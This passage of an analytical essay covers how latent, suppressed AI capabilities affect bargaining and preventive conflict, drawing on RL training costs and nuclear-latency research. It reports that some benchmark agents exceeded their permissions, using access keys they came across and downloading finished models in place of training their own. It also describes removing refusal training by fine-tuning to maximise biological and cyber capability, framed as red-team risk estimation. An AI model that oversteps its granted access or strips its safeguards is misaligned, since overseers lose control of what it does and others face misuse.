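A small update can still take a lot of computation. In the school mathematics experiment, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and wrote four attempts at each problem each time, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Every attempt required running the whole model, no matter how few of its numbers the training then changed.

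Practice on harder skills can take a very long time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 chip-hours. That would cost $250,000 to $300,000 at the H100 price, though they used newer chips. The run would take about four days on 1,000 chips and more than eight months on 16, so a side with a close deadline could need hardware it can't get in time.

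They found that the gain from training follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = G / (1 + (m/C)^k)

Here C is the compute used, G is the largest gain the method can reach, m is the compute needed for half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, using m gives half the gain, 3m gives three quarters and 9m gives nine tenths. A side in a hurry might therefore stop early and fight with a partly improved agent.

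The ceiling on a model's success rate depends on the training method, and more compute can't raise it. When Khatri and colleagues increased the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the predicted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A team that didn't know about this fix could have spent any amount on chips without passing 0.52. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods do better in short runs but worse in long ones, so choosing a method from a quick trial is risky.

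The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of this kind of training at $294,000 for R1, a leading reasoning model, with a final stage that ran for 80 hours on 512 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That sum doesn't include the base model R1 started from. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the first stage of training that model took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million. Turning the base model into a strong reasoner therefore cost about an eighteenth as much as building it, but roughly 15,000 times as much as fine-tuning s1.

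R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics exam, against 56.7% for s1 at its best, though R1 is also a far larger model. DeepSeek also trained a model the same size as s1, with 32 billion weights, on 800,000 examples of reasoning. It scored 72.6% without any long reinforcement learning of its own. Once one party has done the reinforcement learning, others can get much of the benefit by imitation, if they can get the examples.

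Reinforcement learning also depends on the model succeeding occasionally. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and provide no information about which behavior to reinforce.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The closest thing to a direct measurement of realizable strength comes from OpenAI. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download, the company wanted to know how dangerous a determined owner could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an owner with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars. The owner lacks only the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

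The team first removed the model's refusals with a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science tests. The team then tried to make it as strong as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, with very different results in the two fields.

Retraining raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that task.

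In cybersecurity, the training made hardly any difference. The team used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On harder challenges from professional competitions, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The team also built five simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps together. No version of the model took over any of them without hints.

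Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to what limited the model. The model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it lost track of time limits, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and more practice on security puzzles did little to fix those weaknesses.

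In the data-centre dispute, refusal training suppressed A's network skill, so A's case looks more like gpt-oss in biology, where retraining helped. But skill at finding security holes wins a fight only if the agent can also plan, use its tools and keep going. If A is weak at those things, removing its refusals might leave it well short of 0.7.

The test may have underestimated what an owner could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown security holes in real software. They used fairly simple tools and didn't try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Still, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded the retrained model did not reach "High" capability,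 OpenAI's threshold for serious risk, in either field.

The cybersecurity scores are also specific to a model from 2025. Zhang notes that by April 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release over concerns about what it could do in cybersecurity. An agent built on a recent model would probably have fewer of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss.

### Deadlines and skilled labour

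The chip-hours reported in these studies mostly cover a final run that worked. Before that, someone has to choose a method, prepare the data, fix errors and check the result, and extra chips don't speed up all of this work.

*PostTrainBench* shows how much of a deadline this work can take. In each test, an AI agent had ten hours to improve a small open model at a given skill, using one H100 GPU and internet access but no starting code or training data. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a model better at writing short programs. It assembled 203,178 examples and began training, but the training run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was only 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again, then lost more time to a missing file. The final model solved 37.3% of the test problems, up from none.

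The best agent raised the small models' average score across all the tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions released by the models' own developers, who had expert teams and used thousands of chip-hours, averaged 51.1%. But agents sometimes did better than the experts when the goal was narrow. One agent trained a Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version, which had to be good at many things, scored 67%.

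Restoring a single suppressed skill is a narrow goal, so A's side might not need an expert team. Agents are also improving at this work. The average score was 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 and 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. Rank and colleagues published these scores in March 2026, and newer agents are probably better. An inspector who judged A's side by how many machine-learning engineers it employs could soon be badly wrong.

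### Running the restored agent

A's side also needs compute to run the agent before a restored skill is of any use. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes. The four chip-hours that would restore a subject in the 70-billion-weight model could instead let it read and write about 39 million tokens, though an agent working through a long attack can use tokens very quickly.

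Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional security challenges at least once. If each attempt took a million tokens, one challenge would use more than nine times as much compute as the restoration. They add that so many attempts might be feasible for someone privately searching public code for weaknesses. On a live system, that many attempts would probably give the attacker away. In the data-centre dispute, B's side would be watching the machines, so A might get only a few tries before B's side shut it out.

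Longer thinking is another way to turn compute into strength. After training s1, Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes stopped the model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. This raised its score on the mathematics exam from 15 correct answers to 17, but forcing it to continue repeatedly eventually stopped helping.

A larger conflict could require thousands of copies of an agent running at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing partly on industry estimates, puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Few parties could buy or build one after a negotiation had broken down. A side that already had the hardware would have a large advantage over one with equally good weights but no such cluster, and in this dispute the two sides are fighting over the hardware.

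### The agent and the party behind it

A deployed agent usually cannot retrain itself, because its weights stay fixed while people use it, even if it reads new text or keeps notes. To restore its own network skill, A would need a copy of its weights, enough chips, permission to run a training job and a way to deploy the new version. An operator that uses an agent to negotiate has little reason to give it any of these.

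Lack of know-how is becoming a smaller part of the problem. The agents in *PostTrainBench* could carry out fine-tuning, but the researchers supplied the small models and the chip they used. Rank and colleagues also saw some agents exceed their permissions by using access keys they had come across to generate training data, and by downloading finished models instead of training their own. An agent may therefore have more access than its operator thinks.

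An agent or its user can try better prompts, more thinking time and outside tools even without access to the agent's weights. In *The Elicitation Game*'s experiments, putting a few worked examples in the prompt brought out hidden abilities moderately well, though not as well as fine-tuning. So a user who can only send text to the agent might recover part of a hidden skill.

Several parties may each control part of the rest. A company might rent A from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's chips. As long as the developer keeps the weights to itself, it can monitor how customers use the model, change its safety filters or withdraw access. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights, and *MAIAM* cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues that removed a closed model's safety training in this way. The developer could still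 block such a fine-tuning job if it noticed what the customer was doing.

Permission can't always be bought, either. A's developer suppressed the network skill on purpose and may have legal or commercial reasons to keep it suppressed. B's company may even be one of the developer's customers.

When latent capability is at stake, B's side may be bargaining with both A and whoever controls A's weights and hardware. If the developer would restore the skill for this negotiation, its computing hardware and staff count towards A's strength. Otherwise, A's company can count only on what it can get out of the agent as it is. B's side would have to look at contracts and ownership to find out whether the developer would help.

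If the developer has published A's weights, no one needs the developer's permission to use them, and the developer can't take them back. But B's side can also download the weights and restore the same skill in an agent of its own. The advantage would then go to whichever side had the chips, examples and people ready first.

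## When latent capability changes the terms of a bargain

The case for reading A's bargaining power from its weights rests on three premises:

1. A side's bargaining power depends on how it would fare without a deal.
2. How it would fare without a deal depends on the strength it could bring to a conflict.
3. Its agent's weights fix that strength.

If all three premises hold, B should bargain over the data centre as though A's network skill were already restored, regardless of A's test scores. The first two premises come from political scientists' work on war. The third is a claim about AI models and doesn't come from that work.

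### Testing the premises

Fearon's bargaining range supports the first premise, since each end of the range is one side's reservation value. But other things also affect the terms. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) separates a side's military power, which determines its chance of winning a fight, from its political power, which determines its share in peace under the existing rules. In the paper's basic model, these shares are fixed, and a side attacks when its chance of winning, minus the cost of fighting, exceeds its share.

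Suppose a contract gives A's company 30% of the data centre and neither company can reopen it. At A's current strength, a fight is also worth 0.3 to it, so A gains nothing by breaking the contract. Restoring the skill raises the value of a fight to 0.6 while A's share under the contract stays at 0.3, which gives A a strong reason to break it. When terms are this rigid, extra strength makes a fight more likely without improving the deal. Herrera and colleagues report correlations that fit their theory in data on wars between states. They also find that if the sides can renegotiate and nothing is uncertain, a dispute that arises only once always ends in a deal.

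The second premise holds only when fighting is a side's best alternative to a deal. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent whose talks fail can also leave the resource alone. If A's company could rent similar machines elsewhere, and that option were worth 0.5 to it, A would refuse anything below 0.5 even with no network skill. Raising A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.55 would not change its reservation value, because a fight would still be worth only 0.45. Full restoration would raise that value by only 0.1.

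The third premise is the weakest. It fails when both sides run the same published model, because identical weights can't give either side an advantage.

Even when the weights differ, A's chance of winning depends on what B does. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004) models two states that choose how much force to mobilise. If striking first brings no advantage, each state's chance of winning is its share of the total force. With 2 units for A and 3 for B, A's chance is 0.4. If restoring the network skill is like raising A's force to 7 units, A's chance rises to 0.7. But B could respond by raising its own force to 7, lowering A's chance to 0.5. An inspector could not learn from A's weights whether B will do that.

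The third premise is nearly true when A's side has plenty of everything else that restoration needs. A's developer might be in that position, but a customer renting A would not. In cases between these two, B has to work out what restoration is worth to A.

### The value of restoring the ability

Suppose restoration succeeds with probability r = 0.8, and success would raise A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. A's side pays the cost of restoration, k, whether or not it works. Like the cost of fighting, k is a share of the prize. If the disputed capacity is worth $10 million to A's company, k = 0.1 means $1 million.

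On average, trying to restore the skill adds r(0.7 − 0.4) = 0.24 to A's chance of winning. The attempt is therefore worth making only if k is below 0.24. With k = 0.1, a fight is worth

0.4 + 0.24 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.44

to A, where one 0.1 is the cost of fighting and the other is k. A's reservation value is therefore 0.44. That is above the 0.3 its behaviour suggests and below the 0.6 its weights suggest.

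Both simpler estimates would lead B to make the wrong offer. If B makes a final offer of 0.44, A has no reason to fight and B keeps 0.56. If B trusted the weights, it would offer 0.6 and keep only 0.4. If B trusted the test scores, it would offer 0.3, expecting to keep 0.7, but A would refuse, try to restore the skill and fight. B could then expect only 1 − 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.26. With these numbers, B loses more by ignoring the latent skill than by trusting the weights.

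Most of k would probably come from data, skilled staff and access, since the computing power is cheap. Even if k were zero, A's reservation value would be 0.54 rather than 0.6, because restoration fails one time in five.

The fight may also end before restoration is finished. If s is the chance that restoration finishes in time, A's reservation value is 0.3 + 0.24s − k, and restoration is worth starting only if 0.24s exceeds k. For k = 0.1, s must be above about 0.42.

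How long A can take depends on how long fights last. If a fight lasts a week on average and is equally likely to end at any moment, work that takes t days finishes in time with probability e^(−t/7). Three days of work gives s = 0.65, and seven days gives 0.37, which is too low. The limit is about six days. This assumes that A gets the full benefit of the skill whenever it finishes before the fight ends, which favors A.

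| What B's side takes into account | A's reservation value |
|---|---|
| Test scores only | 0.30 |
| Restoration costs 0.1, works 80% of the time and takes seven days of a fight averaging a week | 0.30 |
| The same, but restoration takes three days | 0.36 |
| The same, but restoration always finishes in time | 0.44 |
| Weights only, as if restoration were free, certain and immediate | 0.60 |

In the second row the skill is in A's weights and has no effect on what A would accept.

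### Why both sides would rather leave the ability unused

If A can restore the skill in time, B expects 0.26 from a fight and would concede up to 0.74 to avoid one. Any share for A between 0.44 and 0.74 is then better for both sides than fighting. This range is 0.3 wide, compared with 0.2 in the original example, because a deal now saves k as well as both sides' costs of fighting.

The saving disappears if A restores the skill before bargaining. Suppose the two sides always settle in the middle of the range. A would get 0.7 after a successful restoration and 0.4 after a failed one, for an average of 0.64, and B would average 0.36. Subtracting the 0.1 that A used on the restoration leaves A with 0.54. If they settle beforehand instead, A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.41, so each gains 0.05, which is half of k.

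So A can benefit from a skill it never uses, as long as B believes A could restore it. But if the companies can bargain over the capacity again, A's side could restore the skill the following month and demand more, because it still has the weights.

### Attacking before the other side grows stronger

Fearon's second explanation for war, the difficulty of committing to a deal, applies here even when neither side is hiding anything.

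Suppose the companies divide the data centre's capacity this year and again next year, and the capacity is worth 1 each year. A fight this year would settle who gets the capacity in both years and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A has a 0.2 chance of winning now, but its side will have restored the network skill by next year, raising that chance to 0.7. The example treats restoration as free and certain to keep the arithmetic simple.

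If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year and part of next year's. By next year a fight will be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A, so B will keep at most 0.4 of that prize, for a total of 1.4. If B attacks now, it wins both prizes with probability 0.8, so its expected payoff is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5, which is more than it can get in peace.

The fight is still wasteful. A expects only 0.3 from it, so both sides would prefer a peaceful division that gave A 0.4 over the two years and B 1.6. But B would get 1.6 only if A took no more than 0.4 next year, when A could insist on 0.6. A would benefit from promising restraint now, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

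The result changes if A starts with a 0.4 chance of winning. Attacking now would then give B only 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. A would fight rather than accept less than 0.7 over the two years, so B has to give it at least 0.1 this year. That leaves B with up to 1.3, which is more than it would get by attacking, so peace holds. When A's chance is going to rise to 0.7, B attacks only if A's present chance is below 0.25. A latent ability therefore puts an otherwise weak agent in the most danger.

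*Military Mobilization and Commitment Problems* (Tarar, 2013) studies power shifts that come from mobilising an army, and gives a general condition that covers both cases. In the simplest version of its model, where nothing is hidden, war occurs exactly when the shift is larger than the bargaining surplus, the total the two sides save by not fighting. In the data-centre example the surplus is 0.2. For the weaker A, a fight is worth 0.3 now and 0.6 next year, and this rise of 0.3 exceeds the surplus, so war follows. For the A that starts at 0.4, a fight now is worth 0.7 because it covers both years, and waiting brings no rise.

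Peace in the second case depends heavily on the dispute being short, because B's one good year counts for less as more bad years follow it. If the companies had to divide the capacity for four years, with A rising from 0.4 to 0.7 after the first, B could keep at most 2.0 in peace and would expect 2.3 from attacking.

Doubt about restoration, by contrast, makes peace more attractive to B. If A starts at 0.2 and restoration succeeds only 80% of the time, B can expect to keep 0.5 of next year's prize instead of 0.4. Its best peaceful total rises to 1.5, the same as it would get by attacking, so any further doubt would make peace the better choice for B.

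An accurate inspection could also start a fight in this example. Before the inspection, B's side thinks that A's chance will stay at 0.2. It expects up to 1.7 from peace and 1.5 from attacking, so it leaves A alone. The inspector's report reduces the value of peace to 1.4, which gives B's side a reason to attack. In the one-off bargain, knowing about the latent skill instead helped B avoid a fight by making an acceptable offer.

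### How likely is a preventive attack?

B's calculation assumes that winning this year also decides next year's outcome. That is plausible for territory, but A's side might have a copy of the weights on other machines. If A could return next year with the skill restored regardless of this year's outcome, attacking would bring B 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 this year and at most 0.4 next year, for a total of at most 1.1, compared with 1.4 in peace. An attack is worthwhile only if it destroys or captures something that A's side can't replace, which is more likely to be the chips than the weights, since weights are easy to copy.

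*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises similar doubts about states. It suggests that a state might be unable to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and that policymakers who have never seen superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Only the first of these doubts applies well to the data centre. B's inspector has reported a specific skill, so B has firmer evidence than a government has about a technology nobody has built.

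Estimates of the risk of preventive war between states racing to build advanced AI vary widely. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of variables that affect this risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette's work at the low end of current estimates and work by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at the high end. These writers all focus on new AI systems, and none discusses abilities suppressed in existing ones.

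Suppressed abilities differ from new ones mainly in how fast they can appear. Restoring a suppressed skill may take hours or weeks, while building a stronger model from scratch takes months, so the shift in power could be very sudden. Goldstein, drawing on research into past wars, argues that sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, partly because the declining side has less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation.

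But an attacker needs time as well. If A's side could restore the skill in an afternoon, B would probably have no chance to strike first and should treat A as strong already. If restoring it took years, B would have time to improve its own agent. The most dangerous cases are probably in between, where A is weak for long enough to be attacked but B can't catch up.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

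Since A loses from an attack, its side should be willing to give up some future strength to prevent one. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that when nothing is hidden and countries can negotiate over the sources of their power, power shifts never lead to war. States have agreed to demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes to prevent attacks.

In the two-year example, the A that starts at 0.2 could accept a limit that kept its chance next year at 0.6 instead of 0.7. B could then keep 0.5 of next year's prize. Together with all of this year's prize, that would give B 1.5, as much as it could get by attacking. A would get 0.5, compared with 0.3 if B attacked, so A is better off giving up some of its strength.

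Slowing the rise also helps. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances so rarely provoke preventive wars. They find that allies can compensate a threatened rival with concessions, but only if they limit how strong the alliance becomes or how quickly it takes effect. If the data-centre dispute lasted three years and A jumped from 0.2 to 0.7 after the first, B would gain 0.6 by attacking at the start. If A instead rose to 0.45 in the second year and 0.7 in the third, B would gain only 0.1.

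The weights are a poor thing for an agreement of this kind to limit, because the unlearning experiments suggest that A's side could "remove" the skill and still restore it. A limit on A's chips would be easier to check, but the companies are bargaining over computing capacity, so any share B concedes may speed up the restoration. Goldstein describes the same difficulty for strategically valuable territory such as the Golan Heights, which makes whoever controls it stronger. B could avoid this problem by paying A's company in money.

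A could also arrange to lose something if it breaks its promise, which political scientists call tying hands. Take a deal that gives A 0.2 of the capacity each year in return for leaving the skill dormant. A gets 0.4 in total and B gets 1.6, so both do better than by fighting. If A's side secretly spent 0.1 on restoration and demanded 0.6 next year, it would get 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is 0.3 more than under the deal. A deposit of more than 0.3, held by a neutral party and forfeited if A demanded more than its agreed share, would remove the temptation. The neutral party wouldn't need to inspect A, since A profits from its restored strength only by making the demand.

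This works because the stakes are limited. Patell and Guest consider the much harder case of a United States that might gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to reassure its rivals. The penalty for breaking its promise would have to exceed what even an aggressive government could gain by doing so, and ordinary damage to its reputation would probably be too small. They add that a country's intentions can change as its power grows, so a promise made sincerely now may not reassure anyone.

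They also argue that a promise need not be fully convincing, as the data-centre deal illustrates. If A's side honours the deal, B gets 1.6. If it cheats, B gets 0.8 this year and 0.4 next year, a total of 1.2. B expects 1.5 from attacking, so it prefers the deal if it thinks the chance of cheating is below one in four.

B can tolerate a stronger temptation for A to cheat if B is likely to notice a restoration in progress. If B catches A and attacks, A gets 0.3 from the fight, minus the 0.1 it has already spent. Cheating therefore brings A 0.2 if B detects it and 0.7 if not, compared with 0.4 for keeping the deal. A keeps the deal if the chance of detection is at least 0.6. Below that, B expects A to cheat and attacks before A has done anything.

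The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached this kind of result in a 2014 model of states that choose whether to arm. If a rival can see a state arming, the threat of attack is enough to deter the state from doing so, but if the rival can't see well, it may attack a state that isn't arming. B could therefore gain more from monitoring A's chips and training runs than from inspecting A's weights again.

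AI agents may have ways to commit themselves that states lack. DiGiovanni suggests that they could adopt a commitment through fine-tuning and let others verify it with interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a model. But A's commitment would not bind the people who can retrain it. The developer could restore the network skill and remove the commitment in the same training run. DiGiovanni's model leaves out the strategic choices of the agents' developers, which may matter most when capability is latent.

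### Restoration as a signal and as preparation

A's side might restore the skill during the talks to prove that it can. Slantchev argues that mobilising troops, a similar step, has two effects at once. The state pays for it whatever happens afterwards, and it raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with giving in. In Slantchev's view, earlier theories misunderstood such steps, treating mobilisation either as a costly signal with no effect on the fighting or as unimportant.

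The second effect appears in the restoration example. Before paying k, A would accept any offer above 0.44. Once A has restored the skill, it can't recover k and a fight is worth 0.6, so an offer of 0.5 that it would have accepted earlier is now too low. If B can't or won't raise that offer, the demonstration has given A a reason to fight.

The spending alone may not convince B. An A without the skill could spend 0.1 on a meaningless training run. If B responded by raising its offer from 0.3 to 0.6, the bluff would gain A 0.2 after subtracting that spending. Spending is convincing by itself only if it exceeds the 0.3 that a bluffer could gain. Otherwise, B would want to see the restored skill tested. Bluffs can also succeed in Slantchev's model, when the other side thinks that calling them is too risky.

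One of Slantchev's examples shows how such preparations can end in war. A defender holds territory that is worth 0.6 to it and doesn't know how much a challenger values that territory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fighting would reduce the defender's payoff by 0.2 and the challenger's by only 0.01. The defender's best choice is to spend 0.25 on its forces. A challenger that values the territory below 0.36 stays out, and one that values it at 0.55 or more spends 0.50, and the defender gives in. A challenger between those values spends less and the two sides fight, which happens 19% of the time.

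By then the defender knows exactly how much the challenger values the territory, but it is too late. If it had known from the start that the value was 0.5, it would have spent about 0.37 and the challenger would have backed down. Instead it has spent too much to give in, but not enough to deter the challenger. In Slantchev's model the sides can't renegotiate the division of the territory at that stage, so the example fits disputes with a fixed demand better than ones over a divisible data centre.

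Slantchev also questions whether it makes sense to rank opponents by strength before a crisis, since they partly choose their strength during it. An inspector of A's weights faces the same problem, because whether A fights at 0.4 or 0.7 depends on decisions that A's side may not make until it has seen B's offer.

Mobilising an army takes time, as does retraining a model. Tarar finds that this delay leads to war under broader conditions than simply comparing the power shift with the surplus would imply. When one side also has private information, the power shift can outweigh what mobilisation signals, making war certain. If A's side announced a three-week training run to prove its strength, B would have three weeks to attack before A became stronger.

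## Evidence from states that could build nuclear weapons but have not

Governments have long bargained with capabilities they have not used. Political scientists say a country has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not, and they have argued since the 1980s about whether latency protects a country or gets it better terms. Nuclear latency is the closest human counterpart to A's dormant network skill, although the research on it is about states, not AI models.

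### How far a state is from a bomb

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material that explodes. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% in natural uranium to about 90%. The alternative is plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from used reactor fuel. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) calls a state fully latent when it has a plant that can make enough of either material for at least one bomb.

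Building such a plant from nothing is slow. Fuhrmann reports that countries took about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of bomb material. Of the eighteen that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that separate isotopes), only seven succeeded. Iran needed 21 years to reach a large-scale plant. Japan already has the technology, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could have a crude bomb within a year. Other analysts' estimates range from under six months to two years. The decade or two needed to acquire the ability corresponds roughly to T for a model's skill, and the year or so that a country with the ability needs to build a bomb corresponds roughly to R.

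Public debate usually focuses on "breakout time", which is only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* points out that Iran would need about another year to turn the uranium into a working weapon, however fast it enriched. Breakout time can therefore mislead, as can the chip-hours of an AI system's final training run, because both leave out much of the work.

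### Volpe's middle zone

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) examines when a country can use its nuclear latency to win concessions. It looks at states that made demands of the United States and argues that they faced a dilemma. A state needs real capability to make its threat to build a bomb believable. But the United States also has to believe that concessions will stop the state from building one, and it doubts this more as the state gets closer to having a bomb.

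Suppose the United States would lose 1 unit of value if the other state got a bomb. Paying that state would then be worth no more to the United States than the resulting drop in the probability that it gets one.

| The state's position | Chance of a bomb if Washington refuses | Chance of a bomb if Washington pays | Most that Washington would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a bomb | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
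| Able to make bomb material | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Almost finished | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The state in the last row is the most dangerous, but it can demand less than half as much as the state in the middle row. In Volpe's historical cases, states were consistently in the best bargaining position around the point where they could produce bomb material.

Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme free of restrictions while it was seeking the return of Okinawa, which the United States held from 1945 to 1972. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium unless it received energy assistance. Under a 1994 deal, it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

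Volpe (2023) extends the argument in *Leveraging Latency*, a book whose main cases are Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. Like Japan, West Germany sought firmer protection from its American ally by raising the possibility that it would build nuclear weapons. Iran, by contrast, had to open talks to ward off an attack after its secret facilities were exposed. It then tried to use the programme, which had become a liability, to win concessions.

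These cases are better evidence about bargaining than most, because they show what one side demanded and what it got. But there are few of them, and Volpe chose them from countries that tried to use their latency. It is also hard to know how much the nuclear threat contributed in each case. The United States had other reasons to return Okinawa, such as keeping a valuable ally content.

### Fuhrmann's three mechanisms

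Fuhrmann is mostly interested in deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to do something, such as invade. He describes three ways a state without a bomb might deter an opponent.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if it is attacked. A Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, made this threat openly in 1977, adding that the choice depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". In the data-centre dispute, A's side could likewise threaten to restore the network skill if B took too much. B would then face a stronger rival in every later dispute. The threat works only if B expects A's side not to restore the skill otherwise.

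In deterrence by delayed attack, the state also threatens to use the new weapon before the war ends, so it has to finish the weapon in time. Iraq failed to do this. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to produce a bomb by April 1991. The American-led coalition began its ground offensive on 24 February and liberated Kuwait in four days. Fuhrmann doubts that Iraq would have met its target even if the war had gone on for months. Iraq's latent capability had added nothing to its realizable strength by the time the war ended.

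The third mechanism, deterrence by doubt, depends on an opponent not knowing whether the state already has a bomb. Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, worried that Iraq might have one, but the coalition attacked anyway. Doubt may have had more effect in 1994, when American officials were considering strikes on North Korea. The CIA had put the chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons at 50-50, and Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, thinks that estimate may have influenced some of those officials.

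Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, restated in August what makes success most likely:

- The state has the means to make bomb material.
- It can reassure others that it is not set on building a weapon.
- The stakes are high enough to make its threat believable.

The third condition rules out small disputes. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody would have believed a Japanese threat to build a nuclear bomb in response. Fuhrmann considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed to meet all three conditions.

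Fuhrmann and Volpe agree that a state has to offer reassurance as well as a threat, but they disagree about how the two interact. Volpe thinks reassurance gets harder as capability grows, so being too close to a bomb can hurt a state. Fuhrmann thinks being closer is generally better, because a capable state can still show restraint by joining treaties, admitting inspectors and avoiding work on explosives. In the table's terms, he thinks a state in the last row could lower its 0.70. Japan is his best example, since it has large plants and hardly anyone suspects it of racing to build a bomb.

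Fuhrmann also argues that a latent ability to build a bomb can affect bargaining only if other governments are paying attention to it. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina. But Argentina was working on bomb material, which worried other states, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. Fuhrmann finds no sign that the possibility of a Belgian bomb affected anyone's dealings with Belgium.

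### Mehta and Whitlark's opposite finding

Mehta and Whitlark (2017) tested statistically whether enrichment and reprocessing plants help the countries that have them. They compared measures of this latency with several military and bargaining outcomes, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely than others to become targets in violent disputes. They were more likely to face American sanctions, and they started more disputes.

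Fuhrmann's results are more favourable. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, he used data on nuclear plants from 1939 to 2012 and 20 case studies. He classifies states by intention as well as capability. He calls a programme "unrestrained" if the leadership has decided to build the bomb, gives the work high priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to turn back. He calls all others "restrained". States that had the technology to make bomb material but showed restraint had fewer crises, closer agreement with their rivals on foreign policy and, if they were American allies, more American troops on their soil. Their adversaries were also less likely to build nuclear weapons. When a programme was unrestrained, the same technology deterred less reliably and carried a risk of preventive attack.

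Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. Suppose a state without a plant has a serious crisis in 10 of every 100 years. If a plant cut that to 6 for restrained states and raised it to 14 for unrestrained ones, a sample with equal numbers of each would average 10. A study that did not separate the two groups would find no effect, even though latency changed the risk for every state.

Another difficulty is that fear of attack gives governments more reason to want these plants, so latent states might end up in more disputes even if latency protected them. Fuhrmann says it is unclear whether earlier statistical studies, including one of his own, can support causal conclusions. His later work uses a research design intended to deal with this problem.

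Separating restrained from unrestrained programmes is a sensible response to the averaging problem, but researchers must then judge what leaders had decided. Rival governments had to judge this with less information and could get it wrong. The theory depends on what those rivals believed, which may not match the category a researcher assigns decades later.

The number of disputes is also an incomplete measure of bargaining power. Greater strength shifts Fearon's bargaining range without widening it, so a latent state could get a better share of whatever is in dispute while being attacked as often as before. Mehta and Whitlark's result on violent disputes does not rule this out, though their finding on sanctions suggests that latency harms states in other ways. Volpe's cases give more direct evidence about the terms of a deal, but there are too few of them to show how often latency improves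 those terms.

The evidence suggests that nuclear latency affects bargaining only under some conditions. Even Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be small and inconsistent. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) later discussed both the benefits and harms of latency, and wrote that very little was known about it.

### Iran and the strikes of 2025 and 2026

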